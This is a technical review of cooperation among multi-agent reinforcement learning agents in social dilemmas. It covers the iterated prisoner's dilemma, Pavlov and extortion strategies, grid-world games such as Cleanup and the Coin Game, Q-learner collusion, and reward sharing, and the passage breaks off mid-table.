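# Cooperation in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning, With and Without Modelling Other Agents' Learning

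## What is a sequential social dilemma, and what can a learning agent know about the others?

In multi-agent reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, several agents learn by trial and error in a shared environment. An agent is a program that observes its surroundings, acts, and receives a numerical reward, which it learns to maximize. The agents form a team if they all receive the same reward, and they compete if one agent's gain is always another's loss. In many situations between these two, each agent has its own reward and can gain both by working with the others and by exploiting them. *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Learning* (Du, Leibo and colleagues, 2023) calls this the mixed-motive setting and uses "co-players" for the other agents in it, keeping "opponent" for purely competitive games.

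In mixed-motive games, agents that each learn for themselves often settle into an outcome that is worse for all of them than another they could reach. Researchers have tried two main remedies. One is to change what earns an agent reward or what agents can observe about each other's conduct. The other is to leave the reward unchanged and let each agent account for how its co-players act or learn.

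### Learning from reward

At each time step $t$ an agent observes the state $s_t$ of the environment (or part of it), takes an action $a_t$ and receives a reward $r_t$. The reward that the game itself pays is the *extrinsic* reward. What the agent tries to maximise is the *return*, the sum of all its rewards with later ones counting for less:

$$G = \sum_t \gamma^t r_t$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. At $\gamma = 0.99$, a common choice, a reward 100 steps away counts about 37% as much as an immediate one.

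A *policy* $\pi(a \mid s)$ gives the probability that the agent takes each action, given what it has observed. The *value* of a state is the agent's expected return from that state when it follows its policy, $V_\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}[G \mid s_0 = s]$. The Q-function $Q_\pi(s,a)$ is the same expectation with the first action fixed to $a$.

Two families of algorithms recur throughout the literature. Q-learning keeps an estimate of the Q-function. After every step it moves the estimate towards the reward just received plus the best value it currently expects from the next state $s'$:

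$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\,[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\,]$$

where $\alpha$ is the learning rate. The agent then mostly takes the action with the highest estimate, and now and then a random one so that it keeps exploring. Policy-gradient methods instead adjust the parameters $\theta$ of the policy directly, making an action more likely when the return that follows it is high:

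$$\nabla J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\,[\,Q_\pi(s,a)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\,]$$

where $J$ is the expected return. In practice a neural network usually holds the Q-function or the policy.

Both methods come from the single-agent case, where Q-learning provably converges to the optimal Q-function given finitely many states and a suitable learning rate. The proof assumes that the environment's rules don't change. A co-player that is learning breaks this assumption because its policy changes, so the same action in the same state brings a different reward later in training. This is called non-stationarity. An *independent learner* (called a naive learner in the shaping literature) makes no special allowance for it. It learns to improve its own reward and treats co-players as part of the environment.

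### One payoff table

The standard model of the conflict between individual and group is the prisoner's dilemma. Two players choose at the same moment whether to cooperate or defect. Four letters name the possible payoffs: $R$ (reward) to each if both cooperate, $P$ (punishment) to each if both defect, $T$ (temptation) to a player who defects against a cooperator, and $S$ (sucker) to the cooperator in that case. Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, count such a game as a social dilemma when

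- $R > P$: mutual cooperation beats mutual defection;
- $R > S$: mutual cooperation beats being the lone cooperator;
- $2R > T + S$: mutual cooperation beats taking turns at exploiting each other;
- $T > R$ (they call this greed), or $P > S$ (fear), or both.

The prisoner's dilemma has both greed and fear. The game of Chicken has only greed, and Stag Hunt only fear, so in Stag Hunt a player who is sure of the other's cooperation has no reason to defect. The following payoffs, with the row player's first, satisfy all the inequalities:

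| | Co-player cooperates | Co-player defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player cooperates** | 1, 1 | −1, 2 |
| **Player defects** | 2, −1 | 0, 0 |

*Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2024) and *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues, 2026) use these numbers. *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (Foerster, Chen and colleagues, 2017) uses the same table with 2 subtracted from every entry. The comparisons between outcomes stay the same, but in that paper −1 per step means full cooperation and −2 means full defection.

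Suppose a player cooperates with probability $p$ and its co-player, independently, with probability $q$. The player's expected payoff is

$$pq \cdot 1 + p(1-q)\cdot(-1) + (1-p)q \cdot 2 + (1-p)(1-q)\cdot 0 = -p + 2q.$$

So cooperating lowers the player's payoff by 1 and raises the co-player's by 2, whatever the co-player does. Because this holds in each of the four cells, it also holds for average rates of cooperation over many rounds, even when the players' moves depend on each other. In a single round a player cannot change $q$, so it does best with $p = 0$. Two such players get 0 each, when they would have got 1 each if both had cooperated.

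### What repetition adds

In the *iterated prisoner's dilemma*, the same two players meet round after round, so $q$ can depend on what the player did before. The best-known policy of this kind is *tit-for-tat*, which cooperates first and then copies the co-player's last move. Against tit-for-tat, cooperating lowers the player's reward by 1 now and raises it by 2 in the next round, which is worth $2\gamma$ now. Cooperating is therefore better whenever $\gamma > 1/2$. If this holds for both players, two tit-for-tat players are in a *Nash equilibrium*, a pair of policies from which neither player can gain by changing its policy alone.

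Mutual defection remains an equilibrium as well. Against a co-player that defects whatever happens, a cooperative move costs 1 and buys nothing, in the hundredth round as in the first. The "folk theorem" of game theory, which Foerster and colleagues invoke, goes further: the infinitely repeated game has infinitely many Nash equilibria. Giving agents a memory thus makes cooperation possible without making it likely, a point that Lerer and Peysakhovich (2017), in *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning*, stress about agents trained against copies of themselves. (All this assumes that play has no known last round. With a known end, defection is best in the final round, hence in the one before, and so on back to the start. Weis and colleagues do train with a fixed length of 100 rounds, which they consider long enough for their small networks to behave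 as if the game had no end.)

The sources disagree on whether mutual tit-for-tat is an equilibrium. Foerster and colleagues and Meulemans and colleagues treat it as one, while Lerer and Peysakhovich deny it, arguing that the best response to tit-for-tat is to always cooperate. But an unconditional cooperator and a tit-for-tat player get the same payoff against tit-for-tat, since neither defects first. Tit-for-tat is therefore one of the best responses to itself, which is enough for a Nash equilibrium. The objection does hold under a stricter standard, which requires a best response from every state the game could reach, including states that follow a mistake. If a tit-for-tat player defects by accident, its partner would do better to keep cooperating than to retaliate.

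Retaliation leads the two players to defect in alternation forever, averaging 0.5 each. *Pavlov*, or win-stay, lose-shift, avoids this. It cooperates if both players made the same move last time and defects otherwise. After one accidental defection, two Pavlov players both defect once and then return to cooperation. However, Pavlov does poorly against a player who always defects, because it cooperates every second round and averages −0.5. With this payoff table, Pavlov also narrowly fails to deter cheating. A player who defects against it gets 2 and then 0 before cooperation resumes, compared with 1 and 1 for continuing to cooperate, and any discounting makes the first sequence worth slightly more.

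Tit-for-tat and Pavlov are both *memory-one* policies, which look only at the previous round. Any such policy can be specified by five probabilities of cooperating, one for the opening move and one for each of the four possible outcomes of the last round. Much of what follows needs only a simpler, two-parameter family, in which a player cooperates with probability $b$ after its co-player has defected and $b + k$ after its co-player has cooperated. The parameter $b$ is unconditional generosity, and $k$ is the strength of reciprocity. Tit-for-tat has $b = 0$ and $k = 1$ (plus a cooperative opening), and the unconditional policies have $k = 0$. Pavlov falls outside the family because it also depends on the player's own last move.

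Against a $b, k$ player, one more cooperative move costs 1 and raises the chance of cooperation in the next round by $k$, which is worth $2k\gamma$. Cooperating is the best response exactly when

$$k > \frac{1}{2\gamma},$$

so a patient co-player needs to see reciprocity of a little over one half. Generosity drops out of the condition altogether. A large $b$ is pleasant for the co-player and gives it no reason to cooperate.

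The same arithmetic gives a simple case of *extortion*, a conditional strategy that makes cooperation the co-player's best response while taking the larger share of the gains. Meulemans and colleagues credit William Press and Freeman Dyson with discovering such strategies in 2012. With $b = 0$ and $k = 0.8$, the extortioner never cooperates after the co-player defects, and cooperates only 80% of the time after the co-player cooperates. If $\gamma$ is above 0.625, the co-player still does best to cooperate every time. It then earns $-1 + 2(0.8) = 0.6$ per round, and the extortioner earns $-0.8 + 2 = 1.2$. This two-to-one split holds in the long run however often the co-player cooperates, because the extortioner always cooperates 0.8 times as often. The co-player can therefore reduce the extortioner's gains only by reducing its own. Two players who both follow this rule do badly, because each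 returns only 80% of the other's cooperation and cooperation dwindles to nothing.

### From single moves to whole policies

In the prisoner's dilemma "cooperate" is a button. In most real dilemmas, such as sharing a fishery, cooperating means doing many things over a long time, and an agent has to learn how to do them while it is also learning whether they pay. Leibo and colleagues introduced the *sequential social dilemma* to capture this. They start from a Markov game: an environment with states, in which the players' joint actions determine both the next state and each player's reward. They then pick out two sets of policies that do not overlap, $\Pi^C$ for cooperation and $\Pi^D$ for defection. Pairing policies from these sets gives four long-run payoffs:

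$$R = V^{\pi^C,\pi^C}, \quad P = V^{\pi^D,\pi^D}, \quad S = V^{\pi^C,\pi^D}, \quad T = V^{\pi^D,\pi^C}$$

where each $V$ is the expected return of a player using the first policy against a co-player using the second. The game is a sequential social dilemma if, from at least one starting state, these payoffs satisfy the inequalities listed above.

Defining a sequential social dilemma requires a judgement about which policies count as cooperative. Leibo and colleagues choose a measurable behaviour, such as how often an agent attacks, and set one threshold for cooperation and another for defection; policies between the two count as neither. To estimate the payoffs, they train agents under conditions that produce peaceful or aggressive behaviour, pair the trained agents and average their scores. Whether a game counts as a dilemma therefore depends on the policies tested as well as the rules,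 and can change with the game's parameters. Lerer and Peysakhovich instead define cooperative policies as those that maximise the two players' total payoff, and call a game a social dilemma if no such policies form an equilibrium. Their definition excludes Stag Hunt, which Leibo and colleagues include.

The four-cell table only works for two players, so Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, replace it with a Schelling diagram. This plots one player's payoffs from cooperating and from defecting for each number of others who cooperate. Greed then means that defecting gives a higher payoff than cooperating when many others cooperate, and fear means that it does so when few others cooperate. They call a dilemma *intertemporal* if defection is also the best policy over any sufficiently short stretch of time, so that the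 harm from defecting comes later than the benefit.

### Five games

Five grid-world games carry much of the experimental work. In all of them agents move about a small two-dimensional map.

In *Gathering*, a game from Leibo and colleagues, two players collect apples for a reward of 1 each. A collected apple grows back after a set number of frames. Each player can also fire a beam, and a player hit twice drops out of the game for a while. Hitting the other player earns no reward and only serves to leave the attacker alone with the apples, so frequent use of the beam counts as defection. The experimenters can vary how fast apples grow back and how long a player stays out.

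In *Wolfpack*, from the same paper, two wolves chase a prey. When either one touches it, every wolf within a certain radius receives a reward, which is larger if both are there. Hunting together, or waiting beside the prey for the other wolf, is cooperation; capturing it alone is defection. The two games also differ in which behaviour is harder to learn, which no payoff table shows. Defection is harder in Gathering because it requires hitting a moving target, while cooperation is harder in Wolfpack because the wolves must coordinate.

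Hughes and colleagues built the next two for groups of five. *Cleanup* is a public goods problem, in which someone must give something up to provide what everyone shares. Apples worth 1 each grow in a field. Waste builds up in a separate river and slows their growth, and above a certain level it stops growth entirely. Each episode starts just above that level. An agent can clean the river, but this earns no reward and takes the agent away from the field, where the others eat the apples that its work makes possible.

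*Harvest* is a commons problem in which players are tempted to take too much. An apple is more likely to grow back when more apples remain near it. The chance per step is 0.05 with three or more apples within two squares, 0.005 with only one, and zero with none, so a patch stripped bare never recovers. Players cooperate by holding back, especially from the last apples in a patch. In both *Cleanup* and *Harvest*, players can also fine each other with a beam that takes 1 from its user's reward and 50 from its target's.

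To check that these two games are dilemmas, Hughes and colleagues had to create cooperators and defectors. In Harvest they stopped some agents from picking apples in sparse areas. In Cleanup they took away some agents' ability to clean and gave the rest a small group reward. The resulting Schelling diagrams met the conditions for a sequential social dilemma.

The *Coin Game* comes from Lerer and Peysakhovich. Two players, one red and one blue, move on a five-by-five board where red and blue coins appear. Any coin is worth 1 to the player who picks it up, but if the coin has the other player's colour, the other player loses 2. Players cooperate by taking only coins of their own colour. If both players take coins of either colour, they average zero, as two defectors do in the payoff table. In Foerster and colleagues' version, a new coin appears only after a player has picked up the previous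 one.

### What an agent can represent

Agent 1's expected return, $V^1(\theta^1, \theta^2)$, depends on the parameters of both agents' policies, $\theta^1$ and $\theta^2$. If agent 1 is an independent learner, it adjusts $\theta^1$ to raise this return but has no representation of $\theta^2$, which affects it only through the rewards and observations it receives.

An agent that does *opponent modelling* represents its co-player's policy. For example, it might fit an estimate of $\theta^2$ to the moves it has seen and then look for a good reply. This is valuable against a $b, k$ player with strong reciprocity, because an accurate model shows that the co-player responds to cooperation by cooperating. But if the co-player currently always defects, the best reply under an equally accurate model is to defect.

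A *learning-aware* agent accounts for the fact that $\theta^2$ will change. In the formulation of Foerster and colleagues, it considers $V^1(\theta^1, \theta^2 + \Delta\theta^2)$, where $\Delta\theta^2$ is the co-player's next learning step. That step depends on agent 1's behaviour, because the co-player learns from playing against it. Agent 1 may therefore have a reason to start reciprocating even if the co-player currently defects, because the co-player's next update may make it more cooperative. Acting to influence the co-player's learning in this way is called *opponent shaping*.

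It is not always clear from the algorithm which of these an agent is doing. Meulemans and colleagues give their learning-aware agents a memory that spans many episodes, long enough to observe a co-player's policy changing, while their naive agents see only the current episode. Weis and colleagues use ordinary reinforcement learning to train networks against a varied set of co-players. They do not give the network its co-player's identity, so any model of the co-player has to form inside the network from the history of play.

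What an agent is rewarded for is a separate choice. Wang, Hughes and colleagues (2019), in *Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior*, write an agent's total reward as a sum,

$$r_i = r_i^E + u_i,$$

where $r_i^E$ is the extrinsic reward and $u_i$ is an *intrinsic social reward* that depends on how the other agents are faring. They list opponent modelling and intrinsic motivation as rival categories of solution, next to planning with full knowledge of the rules. Nothing prevents a designer from combining them, though. The inequity-averse agents of Hughes and colleagues lose reward when outcomes are unequal, yet they are independent learners and model nobody. The learning-aware agents of Foerster and colleagues receive only what the game pays them, and they calculate how their behaviour will change what a co-player learns.

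## When do independent learners defect, and when do they cooperate unaided?

Take a reciprocating player from the $b, k$ family and pair it with a co-player that cooperates at rate $q$ whatever has happened before. The reciprocator then cooperates at rate $b + kq$. With the payoff table of the previous section, where cooperating costs 1 and gives the co-player 2, the two players earn on average per round

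$$V^1 = -(b + kq) + 2q, \qquad V^2 = -q + 2(b + kq).$$

Suppose both are independent learners, and each moves its own parameters in the direction that raises its own payoff. The directions are

$$\frac{\partial V^1}{\partial b} = -1, \qquad \frac{\partial V^1}{\partial k} = -q, \qquad \frac{\partial V^2}{\partial q} = -1 + 2k.$$

The reciprocator lowers both its generosity and its reciprocity, $k$, because returning a favour reduces its own payoff each time and its gradient has no term for the effect of $k$ on how the co-player learns. The co-player gains from cooperating only while $k$ is above one half (or $1/2\gamma$, with discounting), so the reciprocator is unlearning the reciprocity that makes its co-player cooperate.

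Suppose the reciprocator starts as tit-for-tat, with $b = 0$ and $k = 1$, the co-player starts at $q = 0.5$, and both learn in small steps at the same speed. At first $q$ climbs to about 0.87. By then $k$ has fallen to one half, and the co-player's gradient changes sign. After that $q$ falls, returning to 0.5 when $k$ reaches zero and then continuing down to zero.

This is an example of non-stationarity. Each player was improving against the other's current policy, but the co-player's best reply changed from cooperation to defection halfway through because the reciprocator was also learning.

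The slide into defection is not inevitable, though. Give both players a $b, k$ rule, and let $p_2$ be the co-player's long-run rate of cooperation. Player 1's gradients become

$$\frac{\partial V^1}{\partial b_1} = \frac{2k_2 - 1}{1 - k_1 k_2}, \qquad \frac{\partial V^1}{\partial k_1} = p_2\,\frac{2k_2 - 1}{1 - k_1 k_2}.$$

Their sign depends only on the co-player's reciprocity. Two identical players that start with $b = 0.1$ and $k = 0.7$ will learn to cooperate more until they always cooperate. If they start with $k = 0.3$ instead, they learn to defect. The game and the learning rule are the same in both cases, so the starting point determines which equilibrium the players reach. This is the problem of *equilibrium selection*. A freshly initialised policy usually depends little on the co-player's last action, so its $k$ is near zero, below the threshold for learning to cooperate. That fits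 the defection that Foerster and colleagues report for independent policy-gradient learners.

### Gathering and Wolfpack

Leibo and colleagues ran the first experiments on independent learners in sequential social dilemmas, using Gathering (apples and a beam) and Wolfpack (two wolves and a prey). Each of the two agents had its own deep Q-network, a neural network that estimates the Q-function. The networks were small, with two hidden layers of 32 units, and took only the agent's current view of the map as input, so an agent had no record of how its co-player had behaved earlier in the episode. Episodes lasted 1,000 steps and the discount factor was 0.99. The agents acted entirely at random at first, and the share of random actions fell to 10% over training.

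In Gathering, the experimenters trained agents for 40 million steps under different apple regrowth times and player removal times, then counted how often each agent fired its beam while both agents were in play. Agents fired most when apples were scarce and a hit removed the other player for a long time. The differences between conditions appeared early in training, and later changes in an agent's beam use were nearly always increases.

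When the trained agents were paired, their payoffs formed a prisoner's dilemma in most of the settings that counted as dilemmas. Two aggressive players do better than one would expect because they take turns knocking each other out, which gives each some time alone with the apples. A peaceful player facing an aggressive one never gets that time.

In Wolfpack, Leibo and colleagues varied the size of the bonus for a joint capture and the radius within which a second wolf shared in it. When either was larger, more wolves were present at each capture. Depending on these settings, the measured payoffs formed a prisoner's dilemma, Chicken or Stag Hunt.

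The Gathering result is better evidence that independent learners follow their incentives than that they can escape a dilemma. When apples are abundant enough, they grow back faster than one agent can eat them, so an agent gains nothing by removing the other player. The agents in that setting are peaceful without having to resist any temptation to defect.

The team also varied the agents. Some of the effects run against what the iterated prisoner's dilemma would suggest:

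- Agents with a higher discount factor defected *more* in both games. Patience helps in the iterated prisoner's dilemma because a reciprocating co-player repays cooperation later. In Gathering it is the attack that pays off later, in apples collected without competition.
- Agents that trained on a larger store of past experience (a million transitions instead of 100,000) defected less in both games. Leibo and colleagues' explanation is that more experience of the other agent helps with dodging the beam in Gathering and with coordinating the hunt in Wolfpack.
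- A larger network made agents more aggressive in Gathering and more cooperative in Wolfpack.

Larger networks helped agents learn whichever behaviour was harder, which was defection in Gathering and cooperation in Wolfpack. This is evidence against the idea that more capable independent learners will automatically cooperate more. But the comparison covers only two network sizes, both tiny by modern standards, so it gives little evidence of how far the pattern extends.

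### Q-learners that find their way to Pavlov

Independent learners can also do much better than this. Bertrand, Duque and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Play Q-Learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, prove that Q-learners which begin by always defecting can teach themselves to cooperate. Their learners remember one round. The state is the pair of moves just played, and the learner keeps a table of eight Q-values, one for each move in each of the four states. Four policies matter here:

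| Policy | After both defected | After both cooperated | After the moves differed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always defect | defect | defect | defect |
| Lose-shift | cooperate | defect | defect |
| Grim trigger | defect | cooperate | defect |
| Pavlov | cooperate | cooperate | defect |

Always defect, grim trigger and Pavlov can each be a fixed point of Q-learning, meaning that when a learner plays the policy against itself, the actions with the highest Q-values are the ones the policy already chooses. Lose-shift and tit-for-tat are never fixed points. Tit-for-tat is ruled out because Q-learning also assigns values to the states that follow a mistake, and in those states tit-for-tat is not a best reply to itself.

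For Pavlov to be a resting point, the future has to matter enough. Cheating a Pavlov player once brings $T$ and then $P$ before cooperation resumes, instead of $R$ twice, so it does not pay when

$$R + \gamma R > T + \gamma P, \qquad \text{that is,} \qquad \gamma > \frac{T - R}{R - P}.$$

The experiments use payoffs that depend on one number $g$ between 1 and 2. Mutual cooperation gives each player $2g$, and mutual defection gives each 2. A lone defector gets $2 + g$ and a lone cooperator gets $g$. At $g = 1.8$ these payoffs are 3.6, 2, 3.8 and 1.8, and the threshold is $0.2/1.6 = 0.125$, well below the experiments' discount factor of 0.6.

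These payoffs are kind to cooperation. A cooperative move costs the player 0.2 and gives the co-player 1.8, nine times as much. In the payoff table of the previous section the benefit is only twice the cost. In any table of this additive sort the condition reads

$$\gamma > \frac{\text{cost}}{\text{benefit} - \text{cost}},$$

which for a cost of 1 and a benefit of 2 requires $\gamma > 1$. No discount factor satisfies that, which is why Pavlov could not deter cheating under that table.

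The proof starts with both players having just defected and with a table of estimated values that favours defection in every state. In this table, $Q(DD, C)$ is the estimated value of cooperating after both players have defected, and the other entries are defined similarly. The proof also requires the initial estimates for cooperation to be optimistic, within limits. At $g = 1.8$ and $\gamma = 0.6$, $Q(DD, C)$ must lie between 5 and 6.5, while $Q(CC, C)$ must lie between 6.5 and 9 and exceed $Q(DD, D)$. Defecting together forever is worth $2/(1 - 0.6) = 5$, and cooperating together forever is worth 9.

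Suppose the initial values are $Q(DD, D) = 6.2$, $Q(DD, C) = 6$, $Q(CC, D) = 8$ and $Q(CC, C) = 7$, and that the learners never explore. They then go through three phases:

1. Both players defect, round after round. Only $Q(DD, D)$ gets updated, and it sinks from 6.2 towards its true value of 5. As soon as it drops below 6, cooperating after mutual defection looks better. The policy is now lose-shift.
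2. Both players cooperate, then both defect, then both cooperate, and so on. $Q(DD, C)$ rises, because it now leads to a round of mutual cooperation. $Q(CC, D)$ falls from 8 towards 6.5, because defecting after mutual cooperation leads to a round of mutual defection. When it passes 7, cooperating looks better in that state too. The policy is now Pavlov.
3. Both players cooperate every round. $Q(CC, C)$ climbs towards 9, and no other entry changes.

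With a learning rate of 0.1, the learners reach Pavlov in about twenty rounds, but this depends heavily on the initial values. If $Q(DD, C)$ starts below 5, the players never leave mutual defection, because $Q(DD, D)$ never falls far enough for them to switch to cooperating. If $Q(CC, C)$ starts below 6.5, they can alternate forever.

The cooperation in the run above depends even more on both players using the same Q-table, a self-play assumption that Bertrand and colleagues call the major limitation of their analysis. Two players with the same table, in a state that looks the same to both, always make the same move. Neither ever defects against a cooperator, so neither the temptation payoff of 3.8 nor the sucker's payoff ever enters the table. The learner is in effect comparing mutual cooperation with mutual defection, and almost any learner would get that comparison right. The discount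 condition plays no part in this run. With suitable initial values, the same path would lead to mutual cooperation even under the less generous payoff table, where a player could profit by defecting alone.

Exploration brings the temptation back, because each player makes its random moves independently of the other. The theorem is weaker in this case. If the learning and exploration rates are small enough, the players reach either Pavlov or lose-shift with high probability. Lose-shift counts as cooperative in the theorem, although players using it cooperate only every other round. The proof bounds the likely number of exploratory moves to show that learning stays close to the path it would take without exploration. In simulations of 2,000 rounds, repeated 100 times for each setting, smaller rates made cooperation more likely. When the players made the unintended move 20% of the time, no run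 ended in cooperation.

Bertrand and colleagues also tried a small neural network in place of the table. They couldn't set the network's Q-values by hand, so they first trained it against a random player. This has a similar effect to optimistic initial values, since defecting against a random player earns 2.9 per round on average, while mutual defection earns only 2. The network then played against itself, with exploration falling from 50% to 1%, and learned Pavlov after about 6,000 iterations. They did five runs, again with shared parameters.

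### Cooperation without memory

*Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion* (Banchio and Mantegazza, 2022) studies learners that have no memory. Each keeps one value estimate for cooperating and one for defecting, and has no record of whether its co-player cooperated in the last round. Such a learner can't reciprocate or punish, and defecting is its best move whatever the co-player does. Yet pairs of these learners can spend most of their time cooperating.

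Independent Q-learners can cycle between cooperation and defection because each updates its estimate for an action only when it takes that action. While two learners are cooperating, each occasionally tries defecting, earns the temptation payoff, and raises its estimate for defection. Eventually one switches to defection, and the other soon follows. Both now defect nearly every round, so their estimates for defection fall fast. Their estimates for cooperation hardly change, since they rarely cooperate, and still reflect the payoffs from when both were cooperating. Cooperation soon looks better again, and both switch back.

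Banchio and Mantegazza call this *spontaneous coupling*. The learners explore independently, but their estimates become correlated because each one's payoffs depend on what both do. They also find that this link breaks if an algorithm updates its estimates for all actions at the same speed, for instance because it learns what the other action would have earned. The cycles then disappear and the learners defect, because their cooperation depended on out-of-date estimates.

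That makes it very different from Pavlov. A Pavlov player responds to a defection by defecting, which makes defection unprofitable if the discount factor is high enough. A player that defected against Banchio and Mantegazza's learners would profit until their estimates adjusted. The rate of cooperation alone might not distinguish the two cases.

### Separate tables and exploration that never stops

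Bertrand and colleagues cite simulations by Barfuss and Meylahn in which players with memory and separate tables switched between policies but mostly played Pavlov. In a much larger study from July 2026, *Equilibrium stability as a driver of cooperation among Q-learners*, Meylahn and Schäfer gave each player its own table and a one-round memory, and held the learning and exploration rates constant. Under these conditions the players never settle, because random moves keep pushing them from one pair of policies into another. Meylahn and Schäfer therefore measure the share of time the players spend in each pair.

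They predict this share from how hard each equilibrium is to leave. A player abandons a policy when noise reverses the order of two Q-values in some state, which is most likely where the gap between them is smallest. Under mutual defection the gap is $P - S$ in every state, the loss from cooperating with a defector for one round. Under Pavlov the smallest gap is the net loss from cheating, $\gamma(R - P) - (T - R)$. If exploration is negligible, Pavlov is the more stable of the two when

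$$\gamma > \frac{(T - R) + (P - S)}{R - P}.$$

In terms of cost and benefit, the numerator has gone from one cost to two, so it is harder for Pavlov to dominate than to exist. Some discount factors let Pavlov exist if the benefit of cooperation is more than twice its cost, but Pavlov can be more stable than mutual defection only if the benefit is more than three times the cost.

Exploration raises the threshold further. For Bertrand and colleagues' payoffs, the threshold is 0.25 without exploration, but under the full formula it rises to about 0.76 when players make the unintended move 20% of the time. Their discount factor of 0.6 lies between these values. The formula was made for players with separate tables, so this is only a rough check, but it agrees with their simulations, which showed no cooperation at that exploration rate.

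Meylahn and Schäfer tested the prediction on 13,680 combinations of payoffs, discount factors, learning rates and exploration rates. For each combination, they ran ten simulations of 200 million rounds, with optimistic, pessimistic or random initial values. The formula scored about 0.91 to 0.92 at predicting whether the learners spent more time on cooperative or defecting policies. On this scale, a perfect classifier scores 1 and one that always gives the same answer scores at most 0.5.

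The score was about 0.95 for predicting whether mutual defection fills less than half of all rounds, but only 0.6 to 0.7 for predicting whether mutual *cooperation* fills at least half. Near the boundary, the players spend many rounds with one cooperating and the other defecting, and each takes both roles about equally often. So the formula locates the point where mutual defection stops filling most rounds, which is some way short of steady cooperation. Meylahn and Schäfer also argue, but have not proved, that the long-run shares do not depend on the initial values, so the theory is partly conjecture.

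In the range they tested, the simulations support that conjecture. Schaefer (2023), in *On the Emergence of Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, had likewise found that optimistic or pessimistic initial values made little difference to where cooperation emerged between Q-learners with a one-round memory. (Cooperation rates between his Q-learners also correlated at above 0.8 with those of people playing under similar conditions in laboratory experiments.)

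I think differences in exploration and time explain why this result seems to contradict Bertrand and colleagues' finding that initial values decide the outcome. Players who explore little or not at all over 2,000 rounds have few chances to leave the path set by their initial values. After 200 million rounds of constant exploration, they have visited every important policy many times, so their starting point no longer matters. Meylahn and Schäfer saw the transition between these cases themselves, since at low learning and exploration rates, runs from different initial values still differed after 200 million rounds.

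### Pricing algorithms

Economists study the same behaviour under the name of collusion and regard it as harmful. Two shops that both keep their prices high are cooperating at their customers' expense. Bertrand and colleagues describe a 2020 paper by Emilio Calvano and colleagues, *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, in which Q-learning algorithms that set prices learned to keep them high through reward and punishment. They also cite a study of German petrol stations, where pricing software raised profit margins only if several competitors had adopted it.

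Researchers disagree about whether the punishments keep prices high. Calvano's algorithms explored less over time, and Abada and Lambin, as reported by Meylahn and Schäfer, object that this decline in exploration drives the cooperative pattern, so the apparent punishments may be a by-product of learning. Once exploration stops, players stay where they are, whether or not that position is stable. Meylahn and Schäfer kept exploration constant to address this objection, and cooperation still dominated for some payoffs. However, their game has two players and two moves, and a real market has many more of both.

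### Which conditions decide the outcome

The two kinds of unaided cooperation differ in whether they require memory. Learners that can't observe past moves can only cooperate by error, as in spontaneous coupling, and more even updating removes the error. With one round of memory, learners can punish defection, so cooperation can be an equilibrium. Leibo and colleagues' agents had no such memory, so they largely couldn't respond to past aggression.

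When the gains from cooperation are too small, as in the previous section's 2-to-1 table, learners that have one round of memory and keep exploring have no robust way to cooperate. Pavlov is not an equilibrium under that table. Grim trigger is an equilibrium if players are patient, but a single accidental defection leads to mutual defection, and the strategy almost never appeared in Meylahn and Schäfer's simulations. Cooperation by independent learners under a 9-to-1 table therefore doesn't contradict their defection under a 2-to-1 table.

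Where the payoffs allow both outcomes, exploration determines how much the initial values matter. Learners that rarely explore stay close to the path they started on, which can end in Pavlov, alternation or permanent defection. Steady exploration removes the effect of the initial values over a very long time, but too much of it destroys Pavlov. Sharing parameters also helps cooperation, because it hides the payoff from defecting alone. A designer who sees a network cooperate when trained against itself has therefore learned little about how it will act towards a partner that can choose differently. Training against varied partners changes this, as Weis and colleagues found, but those partners supply incentives that two identical learners would not have given each other.

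## What happens when other agents' outcomes are written into an agent's reward?

Independent learners may cooperate if the payoffs and exploration rate favour it, but a designer can also encourage cooperation by changing what the learners are rewarded for. Intrinsic social rewards can depend on how much each agent has contributed to the group or on how strongly an agent influences its co-players' actions. The simplest depend only on how much reward the other agents get.

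Suppose player 1 learns from its own payoff plus $w$ times its co-player's. With the usual payoff table, and with $p$ and $q$ as the two players' chances of cooperating, its expected reward per round is

$$(-p + 2q) + w(-q + 2p) = (2w - 1)\,p + (2 - w)\,q.$$

Player 1 cannot change $q$ within a round, so only the first term matters to its choice. That term grows with $p$ whenever $w > 1/2$, which makes cooperation the better move whatever the co-player does. At $w = 0.6$, player 1 learns from these rewards:

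| | Co-player cooperates | Co-player defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 cooperates** | 1.6 | 0.2 |
| **Player 1 defects** | 1.4 | 0 |

In general, the weight $w$ has to exceed the ratio of what an agent loses by cooperating to what its co-player gains. With the 9-to-1 payoffs that Bertrand and colleagues used, the threshold is one ninth.

For a very patient player, one half is also the strength of reciprocity above which cooperation is worthwhile, for the same reason. A cooperative move lowers the player's own reward by 1 and gives someone else 2. The player gains overall if more than half of that 2 comes back, either through the co-player's later moves or through the player's own reward function.

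But learning works very differently in the two cases. Between two reciprocators, the direction of player 1's gradient depends on the co-player's $k$, so where they end up depends on where they start. When the co-player's outcome is written into player 1's reward, the direction depends only on player 1's own $w$, which learning does not change. An independent learner with no memory will learn to cooperate with any co-player, even one that always defects. In that case, player 1 still gets −1 per round from the game and the defector gets 2.

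### How much sharing do the grid-world games need?

Guo, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *SocialJax*, measured something close to this threshold in games where nobody can read it off a table. SocialJax is a suite of nine social-dilemma environments that run fast on graphics processors. In one set of experiments each agent kept a share of its own reward and split the rest equally among its co-players. The incentive then depends on a ratio: how much a reward to one co-player is worth to the agent, compared with the same reward to itself. Apart from an overall scaling, this ratio is $w$. At 0 the agents are selfish, and at 1 they all receive the same reward. The learners used PPO, a common policy-gradient method. Four of the nine games show the range of mean returns:

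| Game | Ratio 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin Game | 39 | 93 | 162 | 163 | 164 |
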